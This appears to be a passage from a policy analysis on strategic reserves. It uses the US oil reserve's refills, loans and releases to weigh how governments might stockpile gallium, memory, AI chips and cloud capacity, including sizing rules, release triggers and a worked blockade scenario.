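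The US oil reserve fills slowly for physical reasons too. According to GAO's *Energy Security* (2026), the reserve was designed to empty about six times faster than it fills. At the end of 2025 it could take in only 440,000 barrels a day, partly because construction had closed one of its four sites.

A reserve that buys slowly may not be full when an emergency comes. A 1 percent limit on price rises would be too strict for gallium. With yearly production of 1,000 tonnes and elasticities that add up to 0.5, the reserve could buy only 5 tonnes a year and would take 20 years to build a stock of 100 tonnes. Allowing a 5 percent rise would shorten this to four years.

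Slow buying can suit a chip reserve because the owner has to keep replacing old chips. An owner who wants to hold 1,500 chips and sells each one after three years has to buy 500 every year.

### The American refill after 2022

A government can also buy more when prices are low, which supports producers in a slump and costs taxpayers less. The United States tried this after selling 180 million barrels of oil in 2022. The White House planned to buy when the main American oil price was at or below about $67 to $72 a barrel (*President Biden to Announce New Actions to Strengthen U.S. Energy Security*, 2022). The government would sign fixed-price contracts in advance, with the first deliveries in 2024 or 2025.

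Under an ordinary index-priced contract, the buyer pays roughly the market price at delivery, while a fixed-price contract sets the price at signing. An oil company that has sold at a fixed $70 a barrel still gets $70 if the market falls to $50, and that protection makes it easier to borrow money for a new well. In exchange, the company gives up $20 a barrel if the market rises to $90.

The Department of Energy's *Procedures for the Acquisition of Petroleum for the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2022) changed the purchasing rules to allow such contracts. The department then tested the idea by seeking up to 3 million barrels, according to its *DOE Announces Repurchase of Oil for the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2022). Bids were due on December 28 for delivery in February, too soon for the contract to finance any drilling.

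The US Department of Energy rejected all the initial bids to resupply the oil stockpile, according to Reuters' *US Department of Energy rejects initial bids to resupply oil stockpile* (2023). The leading oil industry group said it had told officials that the plan would not work as intended, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden oil reserve refill plan won't work, industry group told administration*. Employ America, which had campaigned for fixed prices, blamed the design of the test. Its *Celebrating the Administration's SPR Acquisition* describes too few bidders, high bids, and terms that gave the government options while leaving sellers with the costs.

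Later purchases went better, though the government had to raise its target to $79 and then to just under $80:

| Date of award | Barrels bought (millions) | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 (test) | 0 | – |
| June 2023 | 3.2 | $71.98 |
| November 2023 | 2.7 | $79 |
| March 2024 | 2.8 | $81.32 |
| All purchases to November 2024 | 59 | under $76 |

The first two prices come from the Department of Energy's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Good Deal for Taxpayers* (2023) and a later Department of Energy notice with the same title. The third price was above the target even after the increase, according to Reuters' *US to buy oil for SPR oil at above $79 target price* (2024). In April 2024 the government cancelled a purchase because prices were rising.

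The Department of Energy's *Biden-Harris Administration Makes Final Purchase for the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2024) says that the government secured 200 million barrels. Of these, 140 million were already in the reserve, and Congress had ordered their sale but then agreed to cancel it. The department bought 59 million barrels, a third of what it had sold in the emergency, for about $20 a barrel less than it had received.

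The department bought so little mainly because it ran out of money. The emergency sales had raised $16.95 billion, but Congress took back $10.4 billion when it cancelled the other sales and another $2.05 billion to reduce the deficit. That left about $4.5 billion for oil. BOE Report noted that the price fell to about $67.80 a barrel, inside the original target range, shortly before the November 2024 election. By then the department had bought more than 50 million barrels, and in November it committed the last of its funds.

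It is doubtful that the government ever bought oil at a fixed price. Employ America praised the 2023 purchases as fixed-price contracts, but the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Acquisition of Petroleum for the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2025) states that the department bought the oil at index prices and that its only fixed-price attempt drew no bids. This conflicts with the Reuters report that the department received bids and rejected them. The new administration abolished the fixed-price option in August 2025, arguing in the Federal Register (2025) that it had only confused the industry. If the department is right about the contracts, the refill shows that a government can buy modest amounts at good prices, but it provides no evidence on whether fixed prices lead to new production.

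A fixed target price would work badly for AI chips. At the rate of technical progress given earlier, a $40,000 chip should cost about $31,000 a year later even without a surplus. A government that had promised to buy below $35,000 would then be buying outdated chips. It could instead buy when computing power is, for example, 20 percent cheaper than technical progress alone would explain. A fixed target price works better for ordinary memory, whose generations last for years. In either case, the agency needs the money before a slump begins, because during a slump a shortage seems unlikely and legislators have other priorities.

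### Ordering ahead to support new factories

Arnab Datta and Skanda Amarnath of Employ America want the government to have that money ready. In a chapter of *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (Yu, Ruiz and colleagues, 2025), they argue that private companies build too little storage for extreme years because it would usually sit empty. When demand collapsed in March 2020, American oil storage ran short and the price briefly fell below zero. Producers went bankrupt and the survivors invested little, which contributed to the price shock of 2021 and 2022. A large public buyer in 2020 could have softened both the crash and the later shortage.

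They propose at least $4 billion for purchases in a crash. That would buy 57 million barrels at $70 each, about as much as the whole refill after 2022, or 100 million at $40. They also want a new storage site in Richton, Mississippi, with a pipeline link to Cushing, Oklahoma, where traders deliver oil under the main American futures contract. With that link, government purchases would directly support the price most producers follow.

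Their third proposal is a Strategic Resilience Reserve, which would cover critical minerals and other commodities as well as oil. It would sign long-term fixed-price contracts and pay companies to keep minimum inventories. In a crisis it could sell from its stockpile or trade in the market. For AI inputs, the contracts are the best part of the plan. The trading is riskier and would need a strict limit on losses, because a reserve that regularly defends a price can run out of money, as the tin agreement did.

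Suppose a company plans a gallium plant that will make 50 tonnes a year, and the government agrees to buy 10 tonnes a year for five years at $500 a kilogram. The company can show its bank a guaranteed income of $5 million a year. If Chinese producers push the market price down to $300, the government pays $2 million a year more than the market price to support a second supplier. The plant could still fail, because it has to sell the other 40 tonnes at the lower price.

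Such orders would do little for the most advanced chips, because a reserve of a few thousand chips is too small to influence a decision about a fab. The government would also have to order a chip that nobody has designed yet, unless it contracted for a quantity of computing power and let the supplier deliver the current model.

### What should trigger a release

American law lets the president decide when to release oil and how much, within conditions that Congress set. Loans of oil don't even require a finding of a severe supply interruption, according to Employ America's *A Quick Reaction to the SPR Exchange*. This discretion is useful in an emergency that lawmakers did not foresee, but it makes the reserve hard to predict. Oil & Energy's *Of Excursions and Exchanges* reports that President Trump announced a release in March 2026 only after advisers changed his mind.

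Congress has also used the reserve to raise money. By GAO's count, Congress has ordered sales of nearly 170 million barrels. From 2017 to 2023, sales of 119 million barrels funded federal priorities unrelated to oil.

Publishing the trigger in advance reduces two of the distortions described earlier. Companies are more willing to hold stock, and factory owners to keep spare lines, if they know the government won't sell in an ordinary boom. For chips, the trigger could be deliveries falling below half the contracted amount for 14 days. This rule might miss an unusual emergency, such as a fault that disables one chip model everywhere, so officials could be allowed to release stock without the trigger if they publish their reasons. Such a release would expire after a month unless someone outside the agency renewed it.

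The trigger for a release can be a physical shortage or a high price. When the Department of Energy lent oil to ExxonMobil and BP after the bad weather of October 2026, the shortage was physical and easy to confirm. A loss of supply abroad is harder to separate from its effect on price because, as GAO explains, it now usually reaches Americans as a higher price rather than a shortage. A strict physical trigger might therefore keep the American reserve closed during most oil crises.

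A price trigger, which releases reserves when prices rise, would be a mistake for cloud capacity. When H100 rental prices rose in early 2026, such a rule would have taken chips from some paying customers and given them to others, even though there was no emergency.

### Why governments release reserves to lower prices

When IEA members agreed to the record oil release of March 2026, the American energy secretary said they had accepted "President Trump's request to lower energy prices" (Department of Energy, *United States to Release 172 Million Barrels of Oil*, 2026). Lowering prices is not the official purpose of the IEA system. Sceptics of the 2022 sales from the American reserve had objected that it was meant for supply emergencies (Oil & Gas Journal, *Another SPR crude oil sale announced, revised purchase policy unveiled*).

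A government has good reason to promise not to release its reserve just to lower prices, and later to break that promise. Suppose a release during a boom would save buyers $50 million this year but lead companies to hold less stock of their own, which would cost the country $80 million in later emergencies. Before the boom, the promise is clearly worthwhile. Once prices are high, companies have already bought their stocks, voters want the $50 million now, and most of the $80 million will fall on a future government.

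Companies can predict this, so they may hold less stock from the start. The country then bears much of the loss even if the minister keeps the promise.

A law can make the promise more believable by requiring an independent office to confirm the shortage, so that the minister has to overrule it in public. It can also assign the stock to particular users in advance, as Project Vault's contracts do, which leaves the minister little to release. For minerals, a rule that allows sales at a very high published price may be more credible than a promise never to react to prices. Such a rule needs a limit on weekly sales, or speculators could buy the whole stock at once.

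### Auctions, allocation and loans

An auction sells the goods to the highest bidders. It keeps buyers from getting the goods below the market price and quickly reselling them for a profit, and officials don't have to judge each request. Auctions work well for metal and ordinary memory, but if scarce AI chips were auctioned, an AI developer could outbid every hospital, even if the hospitals' needs were far more urgent.

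A government with 10,000 chips in reserve might set aside 1,500 for essential services and auction the other 8,500. It could charge the services the auction price and give them the money to pay it. A hospital allotted 80 chips that needed only 50 could then keep the money for the other 30, so it would have a reason not to exaggerate its need. If the reserve holds only a few hundred spares, an auction isn't worth organising, and officials should allocate them directly.

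A loan repaid in kind refills the reserve without new public money. The premium on the American oil loans of 2026 averaged about 26 percent, based on the totals in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards Contracts from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026). The minimum premium in a similar loan in 2021 was 3 to 8 percent. Employ America points out that the promised returns also create future demand, which may encourage producers to invest.

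The high premium slowed the release, so a government that wants speed should accept a smaller one. The department chose the bids that offered the largest premium, whereas in 2021 it had favoured companies that could collect the oil soonest. It offered 126 million barrels in the first three tenders and placed about 63 percent of them, S&P Global (2026) reported. Companies then took 58 percent of the next 92.5 million, according to IENE's *US to Loan 53.3 Million Barrels of Oil from Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026). *The Forty Million Barrels That Did Not Clear* (Perera, 2026) reports that in June the department awarded only 500,000 of up to 40 million barrels. The last contracts came only at the end of October.

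Loans in kind would fail for chips if borrowers only had to return the same number of the same model. If a company borrows 100 chips worth $4 million and they lose 30 percent of their value each year, they will be worth $1.96 million after two years. The contract would have to require $4 million worth of the current model, or an equal amount of computing power plus a premium large enough to cover the fall in its price. Gallium can be lent as simply as oil, since a company can borrow 10 tonnes and return 11.

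### How large a reserve should be

A government should add units until the expected loss avoided by one more equals its holding cost. If *p* is the yearly chance of an emergency, *L* is the loss that one more unit would prevent and *h* is its yearly holding cost, the right size is where:

*p* × *L* = *h*

*L* falls as the reserve grows, because the first chips go to the most urgent users. The following figures are invented, but they show how the rule works:

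| Use | Chips needed | Loss avoided per chip in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Reading emergency scans | 100 | $2 million |
| Ambulance dispatch and utilities | 400 | $600,000 |
| Cyber defence | 1,000 | $300,000 |
| Public research | 3,000 | $100,000 |
| Commercial AI training | 20,000 | $40,000 |

With the earlier holding cost of $14,000 and a 5 percent chance of an emergency, a stored chip has to save at least $280,000. The government should therefore store 1,500 chips, enough for the first three uses, at a cost of $21 million a year. Other probabilities give very different answers:

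| Yearly chance of an emergency | Saving needed per chip | Chips to store | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.4 million | 100 | $1.4 million |
| 3% | $467,000 | 500 | $7 million |
| 5% | $280,000 | 1,500 | $21 million |
| 20% | $70,000 | 4,500 | $63 million |

Cheaper instruments justify larger reserves. If the chance of an emergency is 5 percent, a capacity right that costs about $2,400 a year needs to save only $48,000 in that emergency to break even, so the government could reserve 4,500 chips in the cloud. This assumes that rented machines can do the work the emergency requires.

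Nobody knows the chance of a blockade to within a few percentage points. Suppose experts think that it is equally likely to be 1 or 9 percent a year. The average is 5 percent, and the rule again gives 1,500 chips. But the table below shows the expected yearly benefit minus the holding cost:

| Chips stored | If the chance is 1% | If the chance is 9% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.6 million | $16.6 million | $8.6 million |
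| 500 | –$2.6 million | $32.6 million | $15.0 million |
| 1,500 | –$13.6 million | $45.6 million | $16.0 million |

Storing 500 chips gives almost the same average benefit as storing 1,500, with a much smaller loss if the danger turns out to be slight. A government that can expand the reserve when tensions rise should probably start with 500. A government that expects no warning, or is especially worried about the worst case, has a reason to choose 1,500. Crowding out also favours 500. At the earlier cost of $23,300 a year for each chip actually added, the rule gives 500 even at a 5 percent chance.

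Real reserves rarely follow such a calculation. The IEA's 90 days is a rule of thumb. GAO recommended in 2018 that Congress set a target size for the American reserve, and in February 2026 it still listed the matter as open. The Department of Energy completed its last long-term review in 2016.

A target should also count only what the reserve can deliver. At the end of 2025, the American reserve could release oil at 61 percent of its designed rate, and construction and cavern problems had made more than a quarter of its oil unavailable. A chip reserve's target should likewise exclude chips that lack a compatible server or a trained technician.

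### Who pays and who decides

A levy makes the people who use a product pay for its reserve, and it keeps raising money when the government's budget is tight. If a country buys 4 million accelerators a year, a levy of about $5 on each would pay for the 1,500 spares, and $350 would pay for the reserve of 100,000. But the spares mainly protect patients and water customers, so general taxes are a fairer way to pay for them. A levy fits minerals and memory better, because the manufacturers that pay it also get the protection.

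Tax money is less reliable. GAO found that years of tight budgets had left the oil reserve with a growing backlog of repairs. A $1.4 billion modernisation project that began in 2015 was supposed to cover all four sites, but the department dropped one to stay within the limit. GAO has suggested letting the department keep part of what it earns from selling or leasing assets, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO warns of aging US SPR risks, urgent need for long-term planning*. That would help with repairs, but managers who depend on sales might sell at the wrong time. Income from leasing empty storage is safer because it doesn't require selling any of the stock.

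The managers should be independent of both ministers and suppliers. VaultCo is largely free from government control but relies on trading firms. The Center on Global Energy Policy warns that without published rules, these firms could fill the reserve in ways that benefit their own trading. It considers the risk greatest for widely traded metals such as copper, which offer the most chances to profit from price differences.

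An AI reserve would have similar conflicts. A chipmaker that advises on which chips to store has an interest in recommending its own, and a cloud company that certifies its own readiness has an interest in passing. The agency could consult these companies but leave the decision to staff who are barred from owning shares in them, and hire a separate company to test readiness. AI developers should not set the size of a reserve that will run their models.

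Audits have to examine the equipment as well as the accounts. GAO reports that a contractor at one American oil site installed new valve controls too high for workers to reach without a ladder. At another site, the contractor painted the inside of a large tank with unsuitable paint. The Department of Energy has also never formally evaluated how the reserve performed in its largest release, in 2022.

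An auditor can test a chip reserve with only a small sample. If 5 percent of the stored servers don't work, starting 59 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that is faulty. The auditor can then test more if any fail. The test should include running real software, because a server may start normally and still lack the driver that a hospital needs.

### How much to disclose

Secrecy can save money in small markets, which is why VaultCo hides its quantities. It also protects a stock from attack and keeps a hostile country from calculating how long an embargo would have to last.

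Markets react badly to surprises. In March 2026 the energy secretary called the American oil loan a "release", and some traders at first expected an outright sale (Natter, 2026, *U.S. clarifies 172 MMbbl SPR release will be oil exchange*). Companies also can't decide how much stock they need if they don't know how large the public reserve is or when it will open.

A government can publish the release rules, the maximum pace of buying and the total stock while keeping its next purchases and exact storage sites secret. For gallium, it could report the total after a six-month delay. For cloud capacity, it could report the number of reserved chips without naming the buildings. The United States is already fairly open about its oil reserve. GAO's public report lists how much oil each site holds and how fast the site can release it.

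Publishing a weakness is harder to justify before it is fixed. An auditor could give the details to a legislative committee immediately and to the public a year later, so that the agency can't hide a failure permanently.

### Sharing a reserve with allies

Two countries can save money by sharing a reserve if they are unlikely to need it at the same time. Suppose each country has a 5 percent chance each year of losing important data centres to a local attack or disaster, and would then need 1,000 chips. If the two risks are independent, both countries would need chips in the same year only once in 400 years on average. One shared reserve of 1,000 chips therefore gives nearly the same protection as two separate ones, at half the cost.

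Sharing a reserve saves nothing when one event affects both countries. In a blockade of Taiwan, each country would want all 1,000 chips. Allies should therefore share cloud capacity for local outages. For a worldwide chip shortage, they should hold their own spares or agree beforehand how to divide a common stock.

The IEA divides a joint release among its members by fixed shares. The American share is just over 40 percent, so the system depends on the United States choosing to keep a reserve it isn't required to have. An AI agreement would need a minimum contribution from every member and a rule, like the EU's, against blocking stock that belongs to another country. Allies could also take turns buying minerals so that they don't bid against each other in markets as small as the one for gallium.

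### Matching the rules to the inputs

| Input | Instrument | Filling | Release | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Refined metal in a public stock or in manufacturers' accounts | Over several years, partly through contracts with new plants | After a confirmed loss of supply, by auction or loan | Levy or user fees |
| Memory | Duty on server makers and distributors to hold ordinary modules and sell the oldest first | In a glut, with a pause during shortages | Lower the required minimum when factories or shipping stop | Levy |
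| Finished chips | A few hundred to a few thousand spares for named essential services | About a third of the stock each year | To replace failed machines when deliveries stop, by direct allocation | Taxes |
| Cloud capacity | Rights to machines from several providers | When rents are low, with contracts that end in different years | For specific urgent tasks, with a time limit | Taxes |

The memory rule relies on companies that sell memory every day, because the government would be poor at choosing modules and finding buyers for old ones. Its main weakness is that building up stock is expensive in a shortage. A server maker required to do so in 2026 would have paid record prices, so the duty should start small and grow only after prices fall.

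### A blockade from trigger to refill

Suppose a country has followed these rules, and a blockade then closes Taiwan's ports. The country's hospitals, ambulance services and utilities use 5,000 accelerators. The government has 500 compatible spares, rights to 10,000 chips at three cloud companies, and a stock of gallium. Server makers hold two months' supply of ordinary memory.

The spares become available when an independent office confirms, after 14 days, that chip deliveries are below half the contracted amount. If 9 percent of the accelerators fail in a year, the services need about 38 replacements a month, so the stock can last 13 months. A hospital reports a failed chip, sends it in for inspection and receives a replacement.

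The other stocks stay closed at first. Memory still arrives from South Korea. Gallium isn't scarce, and nobody could ship it to Taiwan's factories anyway. Cloud rents double, and several AI companies ask the government to release the 10,000 reserved chips. The office refuses, because those chips are already working for other customers and moving them would add no computing power.

In the tenth week, attackers break into the software of several water utilities. Defenders ask for 4,000 chips to search for other weak points. The minister activates that part of the capacity right for 30 days, and the providers pause training jobs whose owners accepted interruptions in return for lower prices. The defenders return 3,000 chips after three weeks and the rest after 30 days. At $4.50 per chip-hour, the government pays about $10 million on top of the yearly fee.

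The blockade ends after seven months. By then the services have used about 260 spares. The office closes the reserve to new requests once deliveries have stayed above 80 percent of the contracted amount for 30 days.

The government should delay refilling, because every other buyer will also be trying to catch up. Oil markets had the same problem in June 2026. Analysts expected prices to stay above their pre-war level for months after the Strait of Hormuz reopened, which would delay refilling, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *US emergency stockpile dropping to critical levels, DOE continues to release crude*. The agency can wait until delivery times are normal and then buy the 260 chips over a year, along with its usual replacements. If 10 percent of the spares failed to start when hospitals installed them, it should raise the target to about 560, so that 500 will work next time.
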